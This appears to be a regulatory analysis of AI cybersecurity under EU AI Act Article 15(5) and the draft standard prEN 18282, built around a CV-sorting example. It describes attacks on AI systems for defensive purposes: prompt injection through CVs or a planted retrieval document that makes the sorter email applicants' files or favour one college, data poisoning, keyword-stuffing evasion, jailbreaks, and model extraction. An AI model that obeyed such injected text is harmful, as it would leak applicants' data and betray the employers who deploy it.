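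Companies have been slow to take a position on what counts as an AI vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of 264 AI vendors, found that only 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to recognise them, while many firms that build applications on top of models had generic policies that did not address AI. Firms like the CV sorter's provider are in this second group, which has the least guidance. Scope varies even among model providers. OpenAI's CVE policy (2025), for example, covers "technical security vulnerabilities" that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data.

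The CWE list does try to draw the line. Version 4.20, which CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 30 April, added a collection of 17 weaknesses related to AI and divided it into two groups. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has four members:

- failure to detect or handle inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a recognition system;
- failure to check the output of a generative model;
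- prompts built in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions, which allows prompt injection;
- unsafe settings for a generative model, which produce too many erroneous outputs.

The other group contains general software weaknesses that also occur in AI products, such as unsafe loading of files and unnecessary privileges. The entry's other name for unnecessary privileges is "excessive agency", a phrase from discussions of AI agents.

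The two groups in CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* overlap. Of the four AI-specific weaknesses, all except the weakness to altered inputs also appear in the general group. CWE describes the general group as weaknesses that often appear in products without AI, yet it includes prompt injection, which seems to require a language model. Neither group has an entry for poisoned training data or membership inference, although Article 15(5) covers both.

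The CWE program acknowledges that AI attacks are still difficult to tell apart from the weaknesses behind them, and it expects to revise the groups often. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, added ways to record that two weaknesses overlap and to tie guidance to stages of AI development. For now, a standards body could not adopt the CWE division unchanged, because a provider who followed it would miss attacks that the Act names.

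### The replacement test

Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment for deciding whether a vulnerability is AI-specific. It is if it "would be eliminated by replacing the AI model with a non-AI model". They derive the meaning of "non-AI model" from the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which they read as centred on the ability to infer outputs from inputs. A non-AI model is therefore any model without this ability, such as a decision system that follows rules and logic written by human experts. A program that has learned its rules from data still counts as AI.

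They treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities. A weakness that fails the replacement test is therefore still a system vulnerability, and the general duty of resilience in Article 15(5) still applies to it. Although that duty does not by itself cover attacks that only extract information, the subset relation holds for the weaknesses themselves. The test therefore determines which measures a provider must take, not whether it has any duty at all.

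The table applies the test to the CV sorter. In each case, scoring rules written by a recruiter replace the model.

| Weakness | After the replacement | Result of the test | On Article 15(5)'s list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training labels: someone marks rejected applicants as hired | Fixed rules learn nothing from the records, so the weakness disappears | AI-specific | Yes |
| Stolen access key to the applicant database | The key still opens the database | Not AI-specific | No |
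| Model file that runs hidden code when the software loads it | There is no model file to load | AI-specific | Arguably, as model poisoning |
| Membership inference | The rules hold no trace of anyone's training record | AI-specific | Yes, as a confidentiality attack |
| Prompt injection through a CV, in a sorter that can also send email without needing to | Rules do not obey text in a CV, but the needless permission remains | AI-specific as a whole; the permission alone is not | Arguably, as an input designed to make the model err |
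| Evasion of a hand-written filter that screens CVs before the model sees them | The filter and its gaps remain | Not AI-specific | No, since the filter is not an AI model |
| Evasion of the model by a specially written CV | That CV may fail, but applicants can write others that beat the rules | Unclear | Yes |

The test gives sensible results for the poisoned labels, the stolen key and membership inference. It gives two defensible results for the prompt injection case, but a provider would need to know which to use. The test needs work on the remaining cases.

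### Where the test includes too much

Unsafe model files are the clearest example of a weakness that the test wrongly counts as AI-specific. Some common file formats allow a model file to contain code that runs as soon as software opens it, so an attacker can publish a malicious model and take over the computer of anyone who loads it. Replacing the model with rules removes the weakness only because it also removes the file. NVIDIA points out that converting the model to a safe format removes the weakness too, while leaving the model intact. CWE lists the weakness as a general one, and it has affected ordinary software for many years.

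The same thing happens with anything that comes with a model. If the CV sorter uses a language model on another company's servers, the sorter's provider has an access key for that service. Someone who steals the key can run up bills and perhaps read the traffic. Replacing the model with hand-written rules removes the need for both the service and the key, so the test classifies an ordinary stolen key as AI-specific.

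*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorted CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into three classes: "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI". The AI Act has no separate category for supply chain weaknesses, so under Article 15(5) each one must be classed as either AI-specific or not.

### Where it includes too little

Evasion is the more serious problem, because Article 15(5) expressly lists it. Human-written rules can be fooled too. An applicant who learns that the rules award points for the word "leadership" can write it twenty times in white letters on a white background. If the vulnerability is described as applicants manipulating the ranking with a specially written CV, replacing the model with human-written rules doesn't eliminate it, so evasion of the model doesn't count as AI-specific. The replacement does eliminate the vulnerability if it is described more narrowly,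 as a particular odd phrase raising this model's score. The wording of the test allows both descriptions, and a provider who wanted a shorter list of vulnerabilities could choose the first.

Chains of weaknesses raise a similar difficulty. In the prompt injection case, an applicant hides an instruction in a CV to email the other applicants' files to an outside address, and the sorter carries it out. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the CWE entry kept by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, explains that language models are prone to this because they treat all instructions as legitimate. But the best remedy may be the conventional measure of removing the sorter's permission to send email, which works whatever the model does. If the whole chain counts as AI-specific, the provider might concentrate on filtering CVs for suspicious text and leave the permission in place, but if only the injection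 counts, someone else becomes responsible for the permission.

The term "non-AI model" is also unclear. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, which supports Nolte and colleagues. However, the same recital counts some logic- and knowledge-based systems as AI because they infer from knowledge that people have encoded. An elaborate expert system might therefore be AI even though humans wrote all its rules. The draft standard's terminology makes the distinction even less clear, because CEN-CENELEC defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises" and lists a rule among the possible premises. By that definition, applying the recruiter's rules is also inference, so no replacement would count as non-AI. To add the test to their text, the drafters would also have to define the replacement.

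### How to repair it

Most of these faults arise because the test removes too much at once and then checks for too broad a result. A repaired version could define a vulnerability as AI-specific if an attacker exploits what a model has learned, how it learned it, or how it turns inputs into outputs, and if the same exploit would fail against human-written rules that did the same job with the same file formats, accounts and permissions. Anything listed in Article 15(5) would count even if it doesn't meet these conditions.

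Keeping everything except the model constant excludes conventional weaknesses. If the recruiter's rules were stored in the same unsafe file format, the hidden code would still run, so the booby-trapped file is a conventional weakness. The same goes for a compromised access key, since the rules would sit behind the same kind of key. Asking about "the same exploit" ensures that evasion is included, because an odd phrase that happens to raise the model's score has no effect on a rule that counts years of experience. White-on-white keywords might fool both the model and the rules, so the reference to Article 15(5) is needed to include them, because such a CV is still an input designed to make the model err.

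Providers would also have to test each weakness in a chain separately. The injected instruction would be AI-specific and the email permission conventional, and the record should show that they are part of the same chain. If an attacker steals an administrator's password and then tampers with the training data, the conventional weakness is in access control, and the AI-specific one is that the model learns from records nobody has checked.

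A manager can apply the original one-sentence test in a meeting, but the longer version requires some understanding of how the attack works. Some cases would still be hard to classify. For example, an attacker might send inputs that make a language model produce enormously long answers until it has no capacity left for other users. Floods of requests also disrupt ordinary software, and experts could reasonably disagree on whether this is the same exploit. A standard could settle a few such cases by including them as examples.

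### What depends on the answer

The draft standard prEN 18282 covers only AI-specific matters, so a provider needs to know whether a weakness is AI-specific or conventional. A provider who follows the draft must handle an AI-specific weakness through its procedures for identification, measures, testing and documentation. For conventional weaknesses, the draft contains only a note that ICT cybersecurity standards and established practice "typically" cover such things, and the provider gets no presumption of conformity for them.

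Both sets of measures can therefore miss a weakness near the line. At a mid-sized software firm, for example, the data scientists who apply the draft may assume that the IT department handles file formats, and so leave the booby-trapped model file as it is. The IT department scans the firm's programs and servers for known vulnerabilities, but may assume that the data scientists are responsible for models. Each team can show that it followed its own rules, even though nobody has converted the file to a safer format.

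The hand-written filter is in an even worse position because it contains no AI model, so the draft does not apply to it. The usual vulnerability scan won't find its gaps either, because such scans look for known vulnerabilities, and CVE practice normally doesn't count a way past an imperfect filter as a vulnerability. Yet a qualified applicant who loses an interview to someone who gamed the system is harmed equally whether the trick worked on the filter or the model. The general duty in Article 15(5) covers both, since both are part of the high-risk system.

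A narrow reading of "AI-specific" saves providers work under the draft standard but enlarges the part of Article 15(5) for which they must find their own evidence. The provider of a CV sorter assesses it without outside review, so it saves the work immediately and needs the evidence only if an authority asks. The narrow reading will therefore often look like less work overall.

The Act singles out AI-specific vulnerabilities because conventional software security would not reveal problems like the poisoned labels or the membership leak. Much of AI security can still arguably be treated as ordinary software security. ENISA argued in 2023 that AI is in essence software, so software security measures carry over, and CWE observes that many reported AI vulnerabilities result from common software weaknesses. A good conventional security programme would catch the stolen key, the unsafe file and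 the needless permission, and the CRA will require some of this work for many products.

The drafters could make an imperfect definition less risky by requiring providers to record every weakness they find in a high-risk system, classify it, and name the measure or other standard that deals with it. A misclassified weakness would then go to the wrong team, but it would still be recorded and assigned.

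## Which other terms need defining, and what does the draft standard say?

The people who record and assign weaknesses need to use terms in the same way. If the CV sorter's data scientists think data poisoning happens only during training and the IT department thinks it can happen at any time, each will leave part of the problem to the other. Article 15 does not define most of its technical terms, and Working Group 5 has tried to supply definitions in clause 3 of the draft standard.

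The online catalogue iTeh has a longer sample of CEN-CENELEC's text than the free preview. It has eleven more entries, ending at "operational vulnerability" (a weakness in a system's surroundings, configuration or use), and includes most of the attack names. Entries later in the alphabet, where "robustness" and "third party" would come, are not public.

### Cybersecurity or robustness?

The Act separates robustness, covered by Article 15(4), from cybersecurity, covered by Article 15(5), by whether the cause of an error is deliberate. Suppose the surgical system's model labels an artery as safe to cut because a few patches of the camera image are slightly too dark. The error falls under robustness if a smear on the lens caused it and under cybersecurity if someone interfered with the video feed, even if the pixels are identical.

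Other definitions of cybersecurity cover different events. Nolte and colleagues compare the AI Act with the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law behind the EU's cybersecurity certificates. That law defines cybersecurity as protecting systems and people against cyber threats, which can be any events that might damage or disrupt a system, including accidents.

Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, use "robustness" for both. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division into "natural" robustness, against noise and other unintended changes, and "adversarial" robustness, against manipulation. It also cites an international technical report on neural networks, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted, for the view that a robust system maintains its performance under any circumstances, presumably including an attack.

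The Act's history adds to the confusion between robustness and cybersecurity. The Act builds on 2019 ethics guidelines that put resilience to attack under "technical robustness". The Commission's 2021 proposal moved resilience to attack to cybersecurity, but Recital 27 still describes technical robustness partly as resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Careful readers could therefore classify the same attack under either term, depending on which part of the Act they read first.

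The draft standard only partly follows Article 15. Its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems comes from Recital 76 and covers only attacks by malicious third parties. But its definition of a cybersecurity incident, adapted from ISO/IEC 27000, covers any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets, whether or not there was an attack. "Integrity" includes completeness, so an engineer who accidentally deletes a tenth of the CV sorter's training records has caused a cybersecurity incident. The draft should either limit the term to attacks or explain what a provider must do about accidents.

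A separate standard will have to cover robustness, and it is well behind the cybersecurity draft. JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together, in Part 2 of the series that DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes. Robustness now has its own Part 5. DIN opened a project on it on 4 August 2026, three months after the enquiry on the cybersecurity draft began. Working Group 4 is responsible for Part 5, while a different group is writing the cybersecurity standard.

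Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), treats robustness and cybersecurity as overlapping in its guide to robustness. It says security measures protect robustness against attacks, and robustness mechanisms keep the security measures working over time. This seems right in practice. A provider who discovers that slightly dark patches fool the model cannot know whether an attacker or an accident will cause them, so it should record the weakness once and check it against both paragraphs of the Act.

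### Who counts as an attacker?

The drafters kept both the "unauthorised" third parties of Article 15(5) and the "malicious" ones of Recital 76, using the first word in the introduction and the second in the definition of cybersecurity. For an outside hacker with a grudge it makes no difference, but other people are harder to place:

- A researcher who probes the CV sorter without permission, meaning to report what she finds, is unauthorised but not malicious.
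- A recruiter with a valid account who alters hiring records to help a friend is dishonest but has permission to use the system.
- An engineer at the provider who plants a hidden rule in the model has even more access, and it takes some effort to call the provider's own employee a third party.
- The applicant who hides keywords in an invited CV is a doubtful case under "unauthorised", and perhaps means no harm to anybody.

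Who falls under the general duty in Article 15(5) depends on whether "unauthorised" describes the person or the act. If it describes the person, the recruiter, the engineer and the applicant all fall outside the duty. If it describes the act, the recruiter and the applicant are covered, because neither had permission to change the rankings in that way. The second reading makes more sense, because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whoever altered the records, and a provider often cannot tell from the logs whether the change was made by a dishonest recruiter or by a thief with the recruiter's password. The engineer remains a hard case, because an engineer may not count as a "third" party.

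Clause 3 gives some support to a broad reading. Its definition of an attack, taken from ISO/IEC 27000, includes unauthorised use of an asset and does not limit who the attacker can be. In their notes on prompt injection, the drafters call it indirect when the instructions do not come from the user at the time, which implies that the user may be the attacker when it is direct. Nolte and colleagues similarly place jailbreaks, in which people get a language model to ignore its safety limits, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

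JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, *prEN 18228:2026* (2026), counts intentional misuse as a kind of misuse that a provider can reasonably foresee, so ordinary users also matter under it. A provider could therefore hardly ignore the applicant, even if applicants turned out not to be third parties.

The main gap in defining "attacker" is insiders at the provider. A firm that leaves them out has little reason to require a second person to approve changes to the training data, which is one of the cheapest defences against a dishonest engineer. Defining an attacker as anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who acts beyond their permission would close this gap.

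### What the attack names cover

Article 15(5) describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. The draft standard adds a requirement that the input include "a small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input, and drops the requirement that someone designed it.

The size condition suits the slightly altered camera image. It works badly for these inputs:

- a bright sticker on an instrument, which fills a fifth of the picture and confuses the model;
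- a CV with 500 invisible keywords, which looks unchanged on the page although the text has doubled in length;
- a string of gibberish that the CV sorter happens to score highly, which has no typical version to compare it with.

The Act covers all three because they are designed to cause the model to make a mistake. Nolte and colleagues describe adversarial changes as often hard for people to detect, but this doesn't mean the changes must be small.

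Leaving out "designed" has the opposite effect. The smear on the lens is a small change that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, so it meets the draft's definition of an adversarial example, even though it is a robustness issue under the Act.

The draft covers larger inputs under the term "model evasion", which it defines as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs, whatever their size. The same part of clause 10 contains the measures for both model evasion and adversarial examples. However, someone who plans "adversarial testing" from the definition of an adversarial example may try only small changes.

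The definition of evasion is also too loose because it doesn't require the attacker to work through the input. It therefore also covers a hidden rule planted during training that alters behaviour on a class of inputs, which is poisoning. The cybersecurity guide from AESIA (2025) avoids this overlap by limiting evasion to attacks on a system already in use, and it sets no condition on the size of the perturbation. The drafters could adopt that timing, restore the word "designed", and keep the small perturbation only as an example.

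Data poisoning has the reverse problem. The Act limits it to training data, but the drafters widened it to include data that the system uses in retrieval or during inference (running a trained model on new material). Suppose the CV sorter consults a folder of the employer's hiring guidelines before it scores each CV, and someone plants a document there. If the document falsely states that one college's degree is a legal requirement for the job, it is data poisoning under the draft. If it instead contains an instruction to put that college's graduates first, it is also indirect prompt injection, which the draft defines as embedding instructions in data that the system later processes. Neither version is data poisoning under the Act, which would probably treat both as inputs designed to make the model err.

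The label affects what the provider does next. A team that thinks of poisoning will restrict who can add files, check where they come from and look for false content. Guarding the folder this way doesn't stop instructions that arrive in the CVs. The team may also remove the bad records and retrain the model, which is the usual remedy for poisoning. Retraining achieves nothing here because the model never learned from the folder, so deleting the document is enough. A team that thinks of prompt injection will try to stop the model following instructions in documents and limit what the sorter can do if it follows them anyway, but a filter for commands misses the false statement about the degree. The provider therefore needs both sets of measures.

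Because of the draft's layout, how an attack is labelled matters more than it should. Data poisoning has its own part of clause 10, with separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for it, as the Act requires. Prompt injection would probably fit best under the threats to generative AI, which are covered together in about a page without those subdivisions. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* reports that ETSI's finished standard on AI security lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as separate risks. A firm that used both standards would therefore have to reconcile them. It would help to have a simple rule that an attack fitting two definitions needs the measures for both.

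Model poisoning and confidentiality attacks are easier to define. The Act's wording on model poisoning mentions only pre-trained components, so it may not cover someone who tampers with the finished CV model on the provider's server. The draft standard covers this, as well as manipulation of the model's architecture or training process. Its definition of confidentiality attacks includes membership inference, copying a model and extracting its hidden instructions. A note adds that these attacks exploit outputs, responses or interfaces, which doesn't quite fit the entry on model theft, where the thief may have direct access to the model.

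The draft also has an entry for the booby-trapped model file, which it calls a "model deserialization attack". The drafters therefore seem to have included it in the standard, although it exploits a conventional software weakness.

### Model flaws

"Model flaws" needed a definition more than any other term on the Act's list because it has no established meaning in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a coding mistake. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading model flaws as flaws that make it possible to exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities. This reading keeps the term within cybersecurity, but it's hard to apply because a condition that lets an attacker exploit a vulnerability looks like part of the vulnerability itself.

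CEN-CENELEC more usefully defines a model flaw as a weakness or deficiency in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. Such a flaw can result from design choices, coding errors or too few constraints on the model's behaviour. The definition covers bugs and other weaknesses.

A CV sorter can learn to prefer long CVs without anyone coding that preference, and what a model has learned is not obviously part of its design. However, the draft includes parameters in "configuration", and a note elsewhere counts the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as parameters. The preference therefore seems to be a flaw, though a reader has to combine three entries to work this out.

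The definition of a flaw still needs correcting. It describes a flaw as a weakness that "is exploited", but according to a note, flaws exist independently of external attacks. If the definition takes precedence over the note, the preference for long CVs becomes a flaw only when the first applicant takes advantage of it. The drafters should write "can be exploited", as they did for operational vulnerabilities.

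The five verbs also fit flaws poorly. The draft defines each one, and its definition of "control", limiting the consequences of an attack over time, matches the Act well. But it defines "detect" as identifying threats or attacks that occur or are attempted. That works for poisoning, but a flaw exists before any attack, so a provider who watches only for attacks will not discover the preference for long CVs until after applicants have.

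### Two definitions of risk

The draft uses the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights with the severity of that harm. It also defines "cybersecurity risk for AI systems", adapting the CRA's definition, as the probability of an incident combined with the size of the resulting loss or disruption. A note links cybersecurity risk to harm "to an organization".

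The two can rank the same weakness differently. The table compares two weaknesses in the CV sorter, using invented figures and multiplying probability by size, which is the simplest way to combine them. In one, a competitor copies the model by sending it thousands of CVs. In the other, applicants discover a phrase that lifts any CV to the top, and suitable people lose interviews.

| | Copying the model | The trick phrase |
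|---|---|---|
| Probability within a year | 10% | 50% |
| Loss to the provider if it happens | €2,000,000 | €20,000 |
| Probability × loss | €200,000 | €10,000 |
| Suitable applicants who lose interviews if it happens | 0 | 300 |
| Probability × harm | 0 | 150 |

Copying the model is twenty times as serious as the trick phrase when measured by loss, but only the phrase matters when the measure is harm to people. In reality, the copying may lead to harm later, since AESIA points out that an attacker who knows the model can use it to prepare other attacks. A provider with the money to fix only one weakness would prevent the copying under the first definition and deal with the phrase under the second, and only the second choice serves the Act's purpose.

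The definitions also differ in whether they refer to the probability of an incident or of harm. An incident may be likely even when harm is rare, for example if a recruiter checks every top-ranked CV and notices the phrase.

The draft's introduction presents its methods as a contribution to the system's overall risk management, so the drafters probably expect providers to assess harm to people eventually. But clause 9 includes a step for deciding which cybersecurity risks are relevant. If a provider judged relevance by its own losses, it could discard the trick phrase before anyone considered the applicants. *prEN 18228:2026* explicitly excludes managing risks that organisations face. The cybersecurity draft should have the same limit, or at least require providers to assess harm to people before they drop any risk.

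Firms that also fall under the CRA will meet yet another meaning of "likelihood". The cybersecurity draft treats it as the chance of something happening. In iTeh Standards' *prEN 40000-1-1*, a draft vocabulary for the CRA, it is how easily a threat scenario could develop into an incident. An attack that is easy to carry out but that nobody has a reason to attempt would therefore have a low likelihood under the cybersecurity draft and a high one under the CRA vocabulary.

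### How secure, and for how long?

The draft has no entry for "appropriate", the word that determines the required level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues derive a meaning from other articles of the Act. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable overall. They also infer from the wording that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, because providers have less control over attackers. On that reading, the surgical system's provider must do a little more about the accidental smear than about the deliberate interference, even when both produce the same image.

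*prEN 18228:2026* requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The cybersecurity draft lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in the technical documentation. In effect, the provider both chooses the level and justifies it. This may be unavoidable in a standard that must cover both exam software and surgery, but it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" about as open as the Act did.

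Tamponi and colleagues make a level of robustness more concrete by asking which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. The same questions apply to cybersecurity, and the answer can depend heavily on the measure chosen. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 are suitable. Normally the CV sorter finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly recommends 30 others, so its accuracy is 96%. Under attack it finds only 20 of the 50 and still wrongly recommends 30 others, so its accuracy is 94%. Accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points, but the number of suitable people found has halved. A statement of the level of cybersecurity should therefore name the attack, the attacker's means and the measure.

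The standard should also specify what the level applies to. According to the JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. Nolte and colleagues add that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. The draft helps by defining the AI model separately from the system, which the Act does not do. However, its definition is broad enough to cover any computational model that turns input into recommendations or decisions, with or without machine learning. That seems to include a recruiter's hand-written scoring rules.

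"Consistently", which describes how systems must perform over time, has no entry either. Machine learning researchers often measure how steady a model is by the variance of a score, or how far it strays from its average. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance could count as consistent performance, but note that some variation is unavoidable and that the tolerable amount depends on context.

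Consistency is also harder to measure for cybersecurity because attacks change. Suppose the CV sorter resists 90% of a fixed set of trick CVs in each of three years, so the variance is zero. It might resist 90%, then 75%, then 55% of the tricks that applicants actually use in those years. The provider could call the system consistent based on the first set of figures, though an applicant would care about the second. A standard should require providers to measure consistency against current attacks.

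The Act refers to a system's "lifecycle" in Article 15 and its "lifetime" in Article 12, but defines neither. Nolte and colleagues think the words may be synonyms, or that "lifetime" may mean the years in operation and "lifecycle" everything from design to decommissioning. The draft cybersecurity standard uses "life cycle" in its scope without defining it. *prEN 18228:2026* defines the term, but the cybersecurity draft has no normative references, so that definition does not automatically apply. AESIA's list of stages ends with commissioning, which is when many attacks become possible, although its guide also applies to systems already in operation.

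The definition of when the life cycle ends has a greater effect on costs. If the CV sorter's provider withdraws the product in 2030 and an employer keeps using it until 2033, it is unclear whether the provider must maintain its security for those three years. Even after the last employer switches it off, anyone who has kept a copy of the model can still try to learn whose records were in the training data.

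"Circumstances" needs defining because Article 15(5) requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances". Nolte and colleagues read this as any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity. The drafters distinguish circumstances, which are short-term conditions, from the environment, which consists of long-term, structural factors. For example, a hospital surgical system's permanent internet connection is part of its environment, while a visiting technician's laptop that is plugged in for an afternoon is a circumstance.

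The distinction could help a provider plan, but it narrows a word that the Act uses broadly. A provider that applied it strictly could fit its measures to the laptop and disregard the permanent connection, which is probably the greater danger. The drafters are unlikely to intend this, since clause 6, on determining relevant circumstances, also covers the operational context and the system's assets. They could avoid the problem by defining circumstances as Nolte and colleagues do, with the environment as one part of them.

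### Where each term stands

Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission plans further guidelines to help firms comply. Those guidelines could clarify some of these terms. In the table, "settled" means that the draft standard offers a workable definition, though the enquiry comments could still change it.

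| Term | Status | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Partly settled | Whether accidental incidents count |
| Robustness | Open | A standard of its own, on which work has only begun |
| Unauthorised or malicious third parties | Open | One term instead of two, and a rule on insiders |
| Adversarial example and model evasion | Partly settled | Removal of the size condition, and a requirement that someone designed the input |
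| Data poisoning | Partly settled | A rule for attacks that are also prompt injection |
| Direct and indirect prompt injection | Settled | Measures as detailed as those for poisoning |
| Model poisoning | Settled | Nothing major |
| Confidentiality attack | Settled | A small correction to fit theft by direct access |
| Model flaw | Partly settled | "Can be exploited" in place of "is exploited" |
| Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control | Partly settled | A sense of "detect" that fits flaws |
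| Risk | Partly settled | Priority for harm to people over loss to organisations |
| AI model | Partly settled | A boundary with hand-written rules |
| Appropriate | Open | Any level, or a method for setting one |
| Consistently | Open | A measure, and a rule on which attacks to use |
| Lifecycle | Partly settled | A shared definition across the standards, and an end point |
| Circumstances and environment | Partly settled | Long-term conditions within "circumstances" |

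## What must a process for identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities include?

The draft standard deals with the provider's search for weaknesses before the security measures. Clauses 5 to 9 cover the system's circumstances and assets, its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. Clause 12 covers the documentation.

The wording of these clauses is not free to read; only the draft's introduction, table of contents and most of its definitions are. DIN sells the full text of CEN-CENELEC's draft from €149.80, and Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), shows it only to registered users. Access to *Public Enquiry Seminar*, a Danish Standards webinar on the draft, requires filling in a form.

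The best free clue to the rest may be the AI Exchange, a guide to AI security of more than 300 pages. OWASP (2026), the software security non-profit behind it, says the guide contributes directly to the AI Act standards and that its creator, Rob van der Veer, is a co-editor in Working Group 5. The guide therefore shows what at least one drafter considers good practice, but not what the group has made mandatory.

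The table separates what the public text of the draft establishes from what its headings merely suggest.

| Step | Clauses | Known from the text | Inferred from the headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 6.1, 6.2, 6.4 | Definitions of "circumstances" and "environment", and some relevant factors | The provider describes the context and conditions of use |
| Assets | 6.3, Annex D | Annex D is binding | The provider compares its system with a list of AI-specific assets |
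| Vulnerabilities | 7 | The draft offers "methods" for identifying them | The provider follows a set process within a set scope |
| Threats | 8 | The introduction names five kinds | A second process, parallel to the first |
| Links | 5.2, 7.4, 8.4 | Risks can arise when threats exploit vulnerabilities | The provider connects vulnerabilities, threats and measures |
| Risks | 9 | Two definitions of risk, and no separate risk management system | The provider decides which risks are relevant and which to accept |
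| Documentation | 5.4, 12 | The provider must justify alternative measures in the technical documentation | One set of records for each step |

According to CEN-CENELEC's table of contents, clause 7, on identifying vulnerabilities, takes up about one page, while the security measures in clause 10 take up about twelve. One page is enough to require a process and outline its scope, but hardly enough to explain how to carry it out. The clause's usefulness therefore depends largely on whether the drafters specify who searches for vulnerabilities, what information they have, what method they use, how often they search and what they record. Without those details, an auditor can only check that a vulnerability identification document exists.

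### Circumstances and assets

Suppose the CV sorter's provider rebuilds it around a language model. The provider buys a copy of the model from a larger company and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 40,000 past applications from its customers. When the new sorter scores a CV, it looks up the employer's documents, such as job descriptions and hiring guidelines. Recruiters see a ranked list with a short summary of each applicant and usually read only the top 50.

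The draft's introduction mentions several factors that affect whether security measures work, including operational constraints, the properties of the data and model, and the system's scale and real-world surroundings. A provider could cover all of these in one vague paragraph. A stricter rule would require the provider to list every route by which information enters or leaves the system, who controls each route, and what that person could gain by abusing it.

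To do this, the provider has to look at installed systems as well as design documents. In the design, three people in each employer's HR department can add files to the document folder, but one employer's application portal also saves applicants' portfolios there. Strangers can therefore write to a source that the designers considered internal, and the design documents don't show this. A product manager can draft the description, but someone who runs the live system should confirm it. The record could be a dated diagram of a particular version of the system, which an auditor can compare with a real installation.

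The list of AI-specific assets comes next. It is binding, appears in Annex D of the draft, and runs to two pages at most. The draft's definitions suggest what it contains, because drafters seldom define terms they don't use. CEN-CENELEC separately defines fine-tuning data, "inference data" (whatever the model receives in operation, including its standing instructions), and the components that run the model and connect it to its surroundings. It also defines "exposure-restricted data" as data that pose an unacceptable risk if unauthorised parties see them, which could well include past job applications.

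For the recruitment system, a reasonable inventory has eleven entries:

- the purchased model;
- the 40,000 past applications;
- the data for validation and testing;
- the fine-tuned model;
- the standing instructions, or system prompt;
- the document folder;
- the search index built from that folder;
- incoming CVs;
- scores and summaries;
- logs;
- the software that runs the model.

Test data are easy to overlook, but an attacker who can alter both the training data and the test data can make a poisoned model pass its tests.

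ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a finished European standard (EN 304 223), requires a comprehensive inventory of assets and the dependencies between them. In the example, the search index copies new files from the folder every hour, so a planted document can affect rankings the same morning. The inventory should also list each asset's owner, origin, version and location, and who can read or change the asset.

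An auditor can test whether the inventory is accurate by picking an entry and asking to see the asset. A more revealing check is to pick a file from the live server and look for it in the inventory, which shows whether anything is missing.

### The search itself

The identification process has to deal with careless firms that run a standard scan and find no vulnerabilities. A useful mandate would require firms to report such a result in a way that others can check.

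One way to do this is to draw up a grid of the provider's eleven assets against the five items in Article 15(5), which makes 55 combinations. For each one, the provider records either a finding or the reason there is none. Many take seconds. For example, nobody can extract training data from the search index if it contains only the employer's documents. The provider can add a sixth column for attacks that the Act does not name, such as inputs that tie up the model by making it write endless answers, which brings the total to 66. The grid guarantees only that someone considered each combination, not that they knew enough to assess it well.

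The standard should therefore set minimum inputs for the vulnerability search. These could be attack catalogues and research published since the last search, the seller's documentation for the purchased model, customers' reports of odd behaviour, and the results of hands-on tests, which need their own rules. The provider should record each source's date and version. An auditor can then see, for example, that a search missed a newer attack because it used a catalogue from 2023.

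At least one of the people looking for vulnerabilities should know how to attack a machine-learning model, and at least one should not have helped build the system. In a small firm, one outside consultant could meet both conditions. ETSI recommends independent security testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them. The risk management draft has a clause on personnel competence, but the cybersecurity draft has no such heading. Clause 5 or 7 of the cybersecurity draft may still include a sentence on skills.

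A written finding is also more useful if it identifies the attacker, the asset and the reason the attack works. For example, "Anyone who can put text in the document folder can change the ranking, because the model does not separate reference material from instructions" covers all three and points towards a remedy, while "The model is vulnerable to prompt injection" gives little of this information. People can decide whether the weakness is AI-specific, using the replacement test or a better one, after it has been written down.

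### How often to search

The headings of clauses 7 and 8 don't mention repeating the search for vulnerabilities. Clause 11 has a heading on life cycle "triggers", but these concern testing, and the part of Annex A on evolving threats is only guidance. The drafters may have included repeated searches in the general requirements of each clause. If they haven't, a provider could search once before selling the system and argue that it had followed the standard.

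ETSI requires threat modelling and risk management to deal with any security risks that arise when someone adds or updates a setting or configuration option. That is admirably strict, but a team that adjusts dozens of settings a week will soon treat it as a formality. A shorter list of triggers would be easier to follow and to audit:

- a new version of the model;
- a new source of data;
- a new permission for the system;
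- a new kind of customer or use;
- an incident, or a newly published attack that fits the system.

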